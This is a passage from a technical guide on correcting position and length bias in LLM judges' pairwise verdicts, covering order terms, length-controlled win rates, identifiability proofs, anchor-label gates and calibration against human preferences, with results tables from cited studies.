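The main drawback of averaging over both orders is that it doubles the number of queries per comparison. In Fathullah and Gales's tests with Flan-T5, averaging reduced the number of comparisons needed for coherence from 28 to 20, but raised the total number of queries from 28 to about 41. The total also rose for the other three criteria. If the number of queries is fixed and the evaluator only needs a ranking, it may therefore be better to compare more pairs, each in one order.

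Removing the bias doesn't always improve agreement with people either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied a related bias, in which judges favor certain positions in a list of five grades. With ten queries per item, balancing the order of the grades improved agreement with human ratings over a fixed order in 8 of 12 cases. Those eight cases had the most biased judges, and the other four were inconclusive.

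An order term needs only one query per comparison, plus some swapped pairs. It can also correct data already collected in unbalanced orders. But it assumes that β is the same for every pair, which averaging does not. In *PRIMEAPE*, position bias was strongest when judges assessed relevance and weakest when they assessed naturalness, so an evaluator who uses several criteria should fit a separate term for each.

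For most evaluations, it is best to randomize the order, swap a good share of the pairs and include an order term for each judge. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also recommends a Bradley-Terry model with an order term, and its analysis lets position bias vary between judges.

### Why averaging flattens the judge's response

Averaging over the two orders removes the advantage of a slot, but it also makes the judge look less sensitive to quality. Let x be the score gap between two responses and γ = 1/T the judge's sensitivity. The average probability that the judge picks the better response is

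m(x) = ½ [ σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β) ]

When x is zero, the two terms add up to 1, so m(0) = 1/2 and neither response has an advantage. For a small gap, what matters is the slope of m. Both terms have the same slope at x = 0, so

m′(0) = γ σ(β)(1 − σ(β))

To turn this into a slope in log-odds, divide by m(0)(1 − m(0)), which is 1/4. Since σ(β) = (1 + D)/2 and 1 − σ(β) = (1 − D)/2, the result is

slope of the log-odds at x = 0 = 4γ × (1 + D)/2 × (1 − D)/2 = γ(1 − D²)

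Liu and colleagues derive this factor. They also prove that a fit without an order term underestimates the judge's sensitivity when the orders are balanced, the item scores are fixed and β is not zero. If most gaps are small, the fitted sensitivity is close to γ(1 − D²). Randomizing the order has the same effect as averaging, because the expected verdict is again m(x).

| Picks the first of two equal responses | β | D | Sensitivity that remains, 1 − D² |
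|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 96% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 | 36% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 4% |

If the judge in the 90% row has a true sensitivity of 1, then without position bias it would pick a response with a score advantage of 1 in 73% of comparisons. With the bias, it picks that response 96% of the time in the first slot and 23% of the time in the second. The average is 60%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.39 instead of 1. The judge's preference for a slot pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1, where the logistic curve is nearly flat and a difference in quality has little effect. A fit without an order term would make this judge's temperature appear to be about 2.8 times its true value.

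The flattening is proportionally weaker for large gaps. For the same judge, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.39 after averaging, a gap of 2 becomes 0.93, and a gap of 4 becomes 2.56. The averaged log-odds are therefore not additive, since two gaps of 1 sum to 0.78 rather than 0.93. A judge whose preferences fit perfectly on one scale could fail the additivity test from the previous section only because the evaluator averaged its verdicts first.

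Averaging over the two presentation orders never changes which of two responses the model favors. If an evaluator uses one judge, compares all pairs in both orders and only wants a ranking, the flattening does little harm. It matters for win probabilities, and it matters most when comparing or weighting several judges, because averaging reduces the sensitivity of the most biased judges the most.

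An evaluator with access to the judge's token probabilities can average the two log-odds instead of the two probabilities. In the example, the log-odds for the better response are 3.2 in one order and −1.2 in the other, which average to 1. This method depends on reliable probabilities, since a probability very close to 0 or 1 can dominate the average.

### Evidence from four datasets

In Xu and colleagues' panel of eight judges, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had by far the lowest fitted sensitivity. Liu and colleagues found that this judge picked the first slot in more than 99% of its verdicts on pairs it saw in both orders. Across the eight judges, sensitivity fell as the imbalance between the slots rose (Spearman correlation −0.98). The apparent differences in judgment may have been largely due to position bias.

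A reanalysis of 65,208 verdicts from the four datasets that Xu and colleagues released compared two models by their log loss on held-out prompts. Both models had a sensitivity for each judge, and the second also had an order term for each judge.

| Dataset | Verdicts | Log loss without order terms | With order terms | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset with 45 models | 35,839 | 0.623 | 0.482 | 23% |
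| UltraFeedback | 9,726 | 0.609 | 0.505 | 17% |
| MT-Bench | 9,706 | 0.521 | 0.437 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | 9,937 | 0.615 | 0.529 | 14% |

These improvements are far larger than those from Davidson's model of ties, but some of the gain is easy to achieve. If a judge nearly always picks the first slot, a model with an order term can predict its verdicts without any information about the responses. The lower loss shows that the position effects are real and carry over to new prompts, but it does not show that the item scores are more accurate.

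Liu and colleagues also tested the 1 − D² formula on the new dataset, which has 18 judges. They estimated the scores and each judge's β on 594 questions. With these held fixed, they fitted the sensitivities on 198 other questions, once without the order terms and once with them. The formula predicts the ratio of the two sensitivities.

| Judge | D | Predicted ratio, 1 − D² | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
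| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.71 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Sensitivity rose for 14 of the 15 judges compared when the fit included β. For Llama 4 Scout it rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The logarithms of the predicted and observed ratios had a correlation of 0.99, and on average the observed ratio was 1.03 times the predicted one (95% interval 0.98 to 1.08).

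This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it follows from the arithmetic. The prediction and the adjusted fit use the same estimate of β, and both fits use the same verdicts. If the orders are balanced and the score gaps are small, the ratio comes out close to 1 − D² almost regardless of the verdicts. The test confirms that the approximation works for the gaps in real data, but it doesn't establish that the adjusted sensitivities are the true ones.

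The other three judges had no usable ratio. GLM-4.5-Air had a fitted sensitivity of zero without the order term, so its ratio was zero and had no logarithm. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Mixtral 8x7B had a sensitivity of zero with the order term, which left the ratio undefined. These three were also the most biased judges, with D between 0.90 and 0.94, so the test leaves out the cases where the correction would be largest.

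Swap-and-average did not fully restore the sensitivities on this dataset. Across the 15 judges, the median sensitivity after averaging was 93% of the value from a fit with order terms. The figure was 71% for Gemma 3n E4B and 54% for Llama 4 Scout.

### Effects on judges and rankings

An evaluator might drop the least sensitive judges from a panel. Liu and colleagues listed the three least sensitive judges on each dataset, with and without order terms in the model. The two lists were the same on Chatbot Arena, but they differed by one judge on UltraFeedback and on the new dataset, and by two on MT-Bench. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral 8x7B moved from 19th to 15th of 20 judges, and its sensitivity, adjusted for the scale of the scores, rose from 0.014 to 0.604.

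Adding the order terms also moved GPT-4 past Claude-v1 into first place in the MT-Bench ranking. All six models were then in the same order as in a ranking fitted to 1,689 human votes on the same responses. This is encouraging, but the only change was a swap between two adjacent models.

A better test is whether the scores predict individual human votes. Liu and colleagues fixed the scores estimated from the judges' verdicts, used some of the human votes to convert score gaps into probabilities, and predicted the rest. Including order terms lowered the log loss from 0.5687 to 0.5604, a reduction of 0.0083 (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0140). This improvement was far smaller than the improvement in predicting the judges' own verdicts.

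The order terms made a larger difference in simulations, where the true sensitivities are known. With 10,000 verdicts, adding them reduced the typical error in a judge's sensitivity from 0.19 to 0.05. The true values ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8 on the adjusted scale. However, the simulated judges had the constant position effects that the model assumes, which real judges may not have.

### What correction cannot restore

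With balanced orders, a small position bias has little effect on the scores even if the model has no order term. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the scores and sensitivities is roughly proportional to β² in this case. For small β, the factor 1 − D² is about 1 − β²/4, so the estimated sensitivity of a judge with β = 0.2 is only about 1% too low. With unbalanced orders, the error can be proportional to β. In one of their calculations, a judge has a true sensitivity of 1 and β = 1, and the better response comes first in 40% of comparisons. A fit without an order term gives a sensitivity of 0.53. With balanced orders, the estimate would be about 0.80.

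A strong bias also reduces how much each verdict reveals about quality, and no correction can recover that information. That information is again proportional to p(1 − p), with p now the probability that the judge picks the first slot. For two equally good responses, p = (1 + D)/2, so

p(1 − p) = (1 − D²)/4

An unbiased judge with the same sensitivity has p(1 − p) = 1/4. The biased judge's verdicts therefore carry 1 − D² times as much information, the same factor as in the flattening. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time needs about 2.8 times as many verdicts as an unbiased one to measure a small gap equally well. At 99%, it needs about 25 times as many.

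An order term can correct the estimated gap for such a judge, but the confidence interval will be wide. An evaluator deciding whether to drop a judge should therefore check D as well as the adjusted sensitivity. A judge with D = 0.95 may distinguish good responses from bad ones when the slot doesn't decide the verdict, but it would need about ten times as many queries as an unbiased judge, so replacing it will usually be cheaper.

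## Measuring length bias and deciding whether to correct it

Adding a length term to the choice model is as easy as adding an order term, but the result is much harder to interpret. Let x be the length of a response, for example in hundreds of tokens. The log-odds become

log-odds(first over second) = (s_first − s_second)/T + β + c(x_first − x_second)

where β is the order term and c is the length coefficient. If c is 0.2, β is zero and two responses have equal scores, the judge picks a response with 300 extra tokens 65% of the time.

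The order of the responses is unrelated to quality because the evaluator chooses it, but length can be related to quality because a longer response may contain more useful information. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether the verdicts can determine c and whether c measures only bias. Both answers depend on whether the items are single responses or whole models.

### Length-controlled win rates

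In early 2024, AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. Developers could raise a model's win rate by making it write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured this effect on the baseline model, which scores 50% against itself by definition. Against its normal responses, it won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

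Their correction is a logistic regression:

log-odds(model over baseline) = (s_m − s_b) + c_m tanh(Δ/d) + a_m h_q

Here Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, and d is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences have little more effect than large ones. The last term accounts for the difficulty h_q of each instruction. After fitting the model, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length.

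Length control narrowed the range of the baseline's win rate from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.07). Arena voters may like long answers too, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the corrected win rates are free of length bias.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave its good ones unchanged. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict many wins at equal length. In a test with GPT-4's responses, this trick raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on the length coefficient, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model first, and the rate fell to 12.2%. The penalty determines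 how credit is divided between length and quality when the data leave this unclear, as they always do for single responses.

### Why verdicts on single responses cannot determine c

Suppose every item is a single response with its own free score and one fixed length, and set T to 1. Choose any number δ, add δ times its length to each item's score, and subtract δ from the length coefficient:

s_i′ = s_i + δx_i and c′ = c − δ

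If the judge sees item a before item b, the new log-odds are

(s_a + δx_a) − (s_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + β = s_a − s_b + c(x_a − x_b) + β

The terms in δ cancel, so every predicted probability stays the same. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof. The verdicts determine only the apparent score, φ_i = s_i + cx_i, up to the usual constant. They can still determine β, because swapping the order of a pair doesn't change its lengths.

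For example, suppose the judge prefers an elaborate response (x = 1) to a terse one (x = 0) 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. The elaborate response may be better by 1 with no length bias (c = 0), the two may be equally good with c = 1, or the terse response may be better by 0.5 with c = 1.5. Comparisons with other responses can't distinguish these cases, because each of those responses has its own free score too.

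Xu, Zeng and colleagues also checked this on real verdicts. They fixed c at different values, refitted everything else and measured the change in log-likelihood. It was 0.0000 nats in all 48 sets of verdicts, which came from four judges. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The proof holds for any data, so this result confirms the calculation but adds no independent evidence.

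The proof doesn't apply to a curved length term, such as the tanh above, because that term isn't a difference between two item-level quantities. But the estimate of c would then depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, which is a weak basis for a correction.

An evaluator can learn slightly more from a panel of judges. If the judges share one set of scores and judge k has sensitivity γ_k and length coefficient c_k, the same shift of the scores changes every ratio c_k/γ_k equally, so the data identify the differences between these ratios. The evaluator can learn that one judge favors length more than another, but not how much either judge should favor it.

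### How a penalty picks the corrected scores

Software still returns a value for c if the fit includes a ridge penalty. With a penalty of (λ/2)Σs_i² on the scores and (λ_c/2)c² on the coefficient, the value for N items is

ĉ = λN Cov(φ, x) / (λN Var(x) + λ_c)

The formula treats any part of the apparent score that rises with length as bias. In the main experiment of Xu, Zeng and colleagues, N was 30, λ was 1 and λ_c was 0.1. Half the responses were elaborate (x = 1) and half were terse (x = 0), so Var(x) was 0.25. ĉ is therefore 7.5/7.6, or 99%, of the difference between the two groups' average apparent scores. If the elaborate responses average 1.5 higher, the correction subtracts 1.48 from each of their scores, whether or not they are better.

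The penalty therefore assumes that quality is unrelated to length, and tuning its strength on the same verdicts cannot test that assumption. Regressing the uncorrected scores on length and keeping the residuals is simpler, makes the same assumption, and worked equally well. For the five most biased judges, each method found 85% of the best items on average.

### Fifteen judges on answers of known quality

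Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested what correction does when the assumption is true by creating answers whose quality they knew. Each answer gave an overview of the Moon in six statements, which could be true or false. Half the answers also followed each statement with a clause that sounded authoritative but added no content. Whether an answer had these clauses was almost unrelated to its accuracy. Each set of 30 answers contained exactly five without errors, and recall is the share of those five that the fit placed in its top five.

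| Judge | Sets | Length coefficient | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
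| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Seven others | 1 to 3 each | 0.05 to 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The other seven judges were Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two DeepSeek V4 models. The coefficients can be compared across judges because every fit used the same kind of items and the same penalty.

Correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the five cheap judges at the top of the table. The gain was statistically significant for Llama (p = 0.010) and Qwen (p = 0.016). The other three judges had too few sets for any result to reach significance. More comparisons did not help the uncorrected fits, which converged on the wrong five answers. In a second subject, facts about Python and algorithms, correction raised Llama's recall from 0.46 to 0.72.

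The evidence that frontier judges have little bias is weaker. Each judge had only one to three sets, and a judge that already finds all five answers cannot improve. Perfect recall shows that the judge's preference for elaboration was too weak to outweigh a factual error, but that preference could still decide comparisons between equally accurate answers.

Correcting for length bias made the results slightly worse for Claude Haiku 4.5. It did about as much harm to the results for a simulated judge with no bias, whose recall fell from 0.86 to 0.79. Estimating a bias that isn't there adds error to the scores, so applying the correction to every judge as a precaution can make the results worse for unbiased judges.

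Judges may also reward something other than length. In separate tests on pairs with equal content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version every time but penalized answers padded with obvious filler. A token count does not distinguish between these two kinds of extra text. If some responses contain filler and others contain elaboration, the two effects can cancel and leave c near zero, even when the judge reacts strongly to both.

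### When correction removes real quality

If better responses also tend to be longer, the correction removes some of their real advantage. Let c be the judge's true bias per unit of length and b the slope of true quality on length. The apparent score rises with length at a rate of b + c, and the correction removes this entire trend. It replaces an error of c per unit of length with an error of b in the opposite direction. As a rough guide, the correction improves the scores if b is smaller than c and makes them worse if b is larger.

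LLMBar has 419 pairs of responses with human labels, including groups in which the worse response looks more impressive. In one of these groups, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer response in 40% of pairs, while human labelers preferred it in only 13%. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the labels from 58% to 86% in this group, and from 63% to 80% in another. On ordinary pairs, the judge and the labelers preferred the longer response about equally often, and the correction barely changed agreement (94% before and 93% after). Xu, Zeng and colleagues fitted this correction to human labels, so these results do not show that a correction fitted without labels would work.

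On SummEval, the set of news summaries, people tended to rate longer summaries higher. Correcting for length without labels lowered recall of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, recall of the top two fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence of harm because the reference ranking came from GPT-4, which may favor detail for the same reasons as the judge.

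In simulations, correcting for length bias helped steadily less as the correlation between quality and length rose. With 30 items and a true bias of 1, correction began to hurt at a correlation of about 0.5. This threshold was 0.22 when the bias was 0.5, and 0.60 when the bias was 3. It also fell to 0.22 with 15 items. No single threshold works for every task, and an evaluator without trusted labels cannot measure the correlation.

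### Two versions of the same content

An evaluator who controls how the answers are written can make c identifiable. The method has three steps:

1. Write each answer in a terse version and an elaborate version that make the same claims.
2. Have the judge compare the versions in both orders, including the two versions of the same answer.
3. Fit one shared score for the two versions of each answer, together with c and β.

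When the judge compares two versions of one answer, their shared score cancels. If x is 1 for the elaborate version and 0 for the terse one, the log-odds that the judge picks the elaborate version are c + β when it comes first and c − β when it comes second. Log-odds of 1.2 and 0.8, for example, give c = 1 and β = 0.2. The earlier proof fails here because one shared score cannot absorb δx for two different values of x.

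Xu, Zeng and colleagues tried this with four open-weight judges. The table shows how much the log-likelihood changed as c varied by up to 1 in either direction from its estimate.

| Answers, each in two versions | Separate scores for the two versions | One shared score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

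Both columns use the same verdicts. If the likelihood is roughly parabolic and the verdicts are independent, 10.8 nats corresponds to a standard error of about 0.2 for c, and 172.7 nats to about 0.05.

The penalty on the scores should be weak, because a strong one shrinks the estimate of c along with the scores. With 40 answers and λ = 0.2, the estimate was on average within 0.09 of the unpenalized one. At λ = 5, the difference was 0.66.

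In principle, a short and a long version of one answer are enough to determine c, just as one swapped pair is enough for β. An evaluator can therefore rewrite a sample of responses and use the resulting c to correct the others. This assumes the judge reacts to the added text as it does to natural differences in length. Giving both versions the same score also assumes that rewriting leaves quality unchanged. Cutting a caveat from medical advice, for example, makes the answer shorter and worse, and the fit would count the judge's preference for the full version as bias.

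### Switching correction on with anchor labels

If rewriting isn't practical, the evaluator can use anchor labels, a small set of trusted verdicts, to decide whether to correct at all:

1. Collect trusted verdicts on some randomly chosen pairs.
2. Fit the judge's verdicts with and without the length correction.
3. Count how many anchor labels each set of scores agrees with.
4. Use the corrected scores only if they agree with more of the labels.

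Xu, Zeng and colleagues describe the last condition as agreeing "at least as well", which would switch correction on after a tie. Ties should be common with five labels, but correction came on so rarely in their tests that their actual rule was probably stricter. Requiring an improvement is also safer.

The procedure, called a gate, was tested on 100 random sets of labels for each of 60 item sets. A false enable occurs when the gate turns on length correction even though length is a legitimate sign of quality.

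| Anchor labels | Correction on where length was unrelated to quality | False enables in 6,000 decisions | Recall where length was unrelated to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 0.74 |

With 10 or more labels, the gate never wrongly enabled the correction in 6,000 draws. But repeated draws from the same item set are not independent, so the sample size is 60 item sets, not 6,000 draws. The 95% upper bound on the share of item sets where the gate wrongly enables the correction is therefore 6%.

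Even with 40 labels, the gate also left correction off in 41% of the cases where correction would have helped, and recall was 0.76, compared with 0.85 when correction was always on. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons for one item set. The evaluator can reuse the decision for further sets as long as the relation between length and quality stays similar. If the strong judge shares the cheap judge's preference for elaboration, its labels will favor the uncorrected scores, so human labels are the better test.

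### When the items are whole models

A model on a leaderboard has one score, but the length of its responses varies from prompt to prompt. The score cannot account for this variation, so the verdicts can determine c. The estimate depends on whether a model does better than usual when its response is unusually long compared with its opponent's. If the difference in length between each pair of models were the same on every prompt, the verdicts could not determine c here either.

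A length coefficient can mix bias with quality even when it is identified. A model's responses to some prompts may be longer because they contain more useful content, and a careful human would prefer those responses too. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which is the amount of information in a response and does depend on length. In its experiments, length affected verdicts through information mass. It proposes comparing responses of similar length to correct for this.

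*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* reports a length coefficient of 0.163 for GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268). A response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 54% of the time. The paper describes this as a preference for length regardless of content. However, the fit accounts for each model's overall ability but not for the quality of each response, so some of the 0.163 may reflect real differences in quality.

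Questions with known answers give a better test of whether correction improves a ranking. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had judges compare free-form answers from 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks, without showing the judges the correct answers. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, Bradley-Terry put 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four benchmarks and 20% on the fifth. Adding terms for length, headers, bold text and lists reduced these errors only slightly.

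Correction made little difference even though nearly 58% of the comparisons paired two correct answers or two incorrect ones, where one might expect appearance to matter most. Rankings based on only those comparisons still had a Kendall correlation of 0.68 with the accuracy rankings, compared with 0.80 for all comparisons.

This is partly because some features of an answer's appearance are related to accuracy. Less accurate models often failed to stop after their final answer and repeated themselves. To test whether judges reacted to this, Remeli and Hardt added repeated text to one answer in each of 500 pairs. With o3 as the judge, the first answer's chance of winning fell from 65% to 29% when it contained the repetition and rose to 81% when its opponent did. The effect nearly vanished when exactly one answer was correct. Removing the effect of repetition from the scores would have discarded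 a useful clue about accuracy. These results may not apply to open-ended tasks, or to models trained to win comparisons.

### Length effects in other studies

Some recent measurements of length bias are close to zero. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench responses with the verdicts of 21 judges and found that every correlation was below 0.011. They conclude that evaluators using standard pairwise instructions no longer need to give length bias much attention.

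That conclusion is too strong, because Norman and colleagues did not hold quality fixed. If the longer responses in a dataset are often worse, a judge that favors length can still have a correlation of zero. GPT-4o-mini had the highest correlation in their study, at only 0.010, yet it always chose the elaborate version in the equal-content test of Xu, Zeng and colleagues. Norman and colleagues also used a single set of instructions and turned off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering.

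Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, found a small length effect when GPT-5.2 ranked answers from five versions of a Llama model. The longer answer won 53.7% of the 149,290 pairwise results implied by the rankings. This figure isn't adjusted for differences in answer quality either.

Controlled pairs show larger differences between judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Other pairs had the same content in plain text and in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and lists. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer or formatted version than the other version, on a scale from −1 to 1.

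| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error for length can be as high as 0.14, so the values for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with no preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had perfect recall in the Moon experiment, so its result here is a reason not to assume that strong models are unbiased. On 25 other pairs, Soumik cut off one answer so that the longer one really was more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, including the two that showed no preference for expanded text.

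Formatting may need its own term in the choice model. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A length term alone would miss this preference, or absorb part of it if longer responses contain more formatting.

### A decision rule

An evaluator can work through these steps for each judge and task:

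1. **Check whether length could change the conclusion.** If A leads B, the lead disappears at c = (φ_A − φ_B)/(x_A − x_B). With a lead of 0.6 and one extra unit of length, that is c = 0.6. If A is shorter, a preference for length cannot explain its lead. If no plausible c would reverse the result, report the uncorrected scores and the value of c at which they would change.
2. **For single responses, rewrite a sample at two lengths.** Estimate c from these versions, and correct the scores only if its confidence interval excludes zero and the rewriting did not change the quality.
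3. **If rewriting isn't possible, use anchor labels.** Collect about 40, preferably from people, and correct only if agreement with them improves. Repeat the check when the judge or the kind of task changes.
4. **For whole models, fit the scores with and without the length term.** Report both rankings. If they disagree about two models, treat the order of those models as unsettled unless trusted labels clearly favor one ranking.
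5. **With neither rewritten responses nor labels, leave scores for single responses uncorrected.** Publish the range of c over which the main result holds, and don't describe any set of scores as free of length bias.

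## Checking and calibrating scores against human preferences

A choice model can predict a judge's next verdict well and still predict human preferences poorly, so testing its scores against those preferences requires human votes. In Liu and colleagues' work, for example, adding order terms improved predictions of judges' verdicts far more than predictions of human votes.

### Three ways to test

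Rank correlation, which Qian and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used, compares how the judge's scores and human scores order the items. It is coarse when there are few items. With six models, swapping two neighbors lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.94, while with 20 models it stays above 0.99. The human ranking also contains errors. To estimate their size, an evaluator can split the human votes at random, fit scores to each half and correlate the two sets. If the halves correlate at 0.81, even perfectly accurate scores would correlate with either half at only about 0.9.

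Log loss on human votes also tests the size of the score gaps. The evaluator keeps the judge's scores fixed and fits two numbers, a and b, to some of the human votes:

log-odds(a person prefers first over second) = a + b(s_first − s_second)

The intercept a absorbs any voter preference for a slot, and the slope b converts the judge's scale into the voters' scale. The evaluator then predicts the remaining votes, on prompts not used in the fit. Without b, an overconfident judge would do badly even if it ranked every item correctly. A score gap of 2 implies a win rate of 88% on the judge's scale, but only 69% among people if b is 0.4.

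Agreement with human preferences on single pairs is the easiest test to explain, and agreement between people is usually treated as its upper limit. People agreed with each other on about 63% of MT-Bench comparisons, or 81% when ties are excluded, according to earlier figures that *MindTailor* (2026) uses as a reference. Yagubyan cites 66% for Chatbot Arena.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If 70% of people prefer response A, two random people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a judge that always picks A agrees with 70% of them. When people agree with each other on 81% of pairs, the best possible judge agrees with them on 81% to 89%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. When people agree on 66%, the range is 66% to 78%. A judge that exceeds the human agreement rate may just be good at predicting the majority view.

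Agreement between judges cannot replace any of these tests. The three judges in *MindTailor* agreed with one another on 82% to 91% of comparisons without ties, but judges can also agree because they share a bias.

### Rescaling the judge's scores

If the judge ranks items well but its score gaps are too large or too small, a few human votes can correct the scale:

1. Fit scores to the judge's verdicts, with an order term.
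2. Draw a random sample of the same comparisons and have people vote on them.
3. Fit a and b to these votes, as in the log loss test.
4. Multiply every score gap by b.

With 100 votes on pairs whose gaps are typically about 1, the standard error of b is about 0.2. Rescaling cannot change the ranking unless b is negative, so it doesn't help when the judge ranks the wrong items higher. A small b may mean that the judge exaggerates small differences, that it is often wrong, or that people disagree so much that their pooled votes are close to even.

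### Modeling the gap between judge and people

A judge may also weigh certain features differently from people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a model called Bridge that estimates these differences:

judge's log-odds = β × (people's log-odds) + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is a difference between the two responses in some feature, such as length, and each γ measures how much more the judge rewards that feature than people do. Nobody observes people's log-odds directly, but the evaluator can still fit the model:

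1. Obtain the judge's probability for each possible verdict, from token probabilities or from repeated answers.
2. Turn these probabilities into one number per comparison. With two possible verdicts, this is the judge's log-odds. With ties, the method looks for the numbers and cutoffs that best reproduce all three probabilities.
3. Run a logistic regression of the human votes on this number and the features. If there are ties, use the ordinal version, which handles ordered outcomes.
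4. Subtract the feature terms from the judge's number and divide by β to estimate people's log-odds.

Suppose β is 2.5 and γ is −0.5 per unit of length, so the judge undervalues length. If the judge's log-odds for A are 1 and both responses are equally long, people's log-odds are 0.4, or 60% for A. If A is one unit longer, people's log-odds are 0.6, or 65%.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge on six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, using Chatbot Arena votes and BigGen Bench grades, with 20 to 320 human labels. Without features, Bridge reduces to rescaling, but it still improved average accuracy, calibration and log loss over the raw judges. An ordinary logistic regression on the judges' probabilities improved them too, and Bridge clearly beat it only on BigGen Bench. Adding features can improve predictions further, but most of the gain came from rescaling.

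The features are more useful for finding where judges and people differ. On Chatbot Arena, all six judges gave less credit than voters did to length and to creative, engaging writing, and more credit to bold text. The length coefficient ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1 nano. These coefficients compare judges with voters, so they are compatible with the evidence that judges favor long responses, since judges may favor length but less than Arena voters do.

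Part of the result may also be an artifact. Bridge assumes that people's preferences and the listed features determine the judge's log-odds with no random error. Suppose people tend to prefer longer responses, and a judge weighs length just as they do but makes random mistakes. Length then helps to predict the votes the judge got wrong, so the regression makes the judge appear to undervalue length. Under either explanation, someone predicting Arena votes should give long responses more credit than these judges did, though someone measuring accuracy may need the opposite correction.

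### Correcting win rates and widening the intervals

Rescaling and Bridge both depend on a model of how judges relate to people. Prediction-powered inference needs no such model. It measures the judge's average error on a small labeled sample and subtracts it from the judge's result on a large one. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, apply it to each model's win rate against a randomly chosen opponent:

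1. Have the judge compare N pairs of responses.
2. Have both the judge and people compare n other pairs, drawn at random from the same source.
3. Compute the corrected win rate, λJ_N − (λJ_n − H_n). J_N and J_n are the judge's win rates for the model on the two samples, and H_n is the human one.
4. Choose λ, between 0 and 1, to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Suppose a judge gives a model a win rate of 70% on 5,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the judge gives the model a win rate of 68% and people give it 60%. The judge agrees with people on 70% of those 500 pairs.

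| Estimate | Win rate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70.0% | 0.6 |
| People alone | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 62.0% | 2.5 |
| Corrected, λ = 0.34 | 60.7% | 2.1 |

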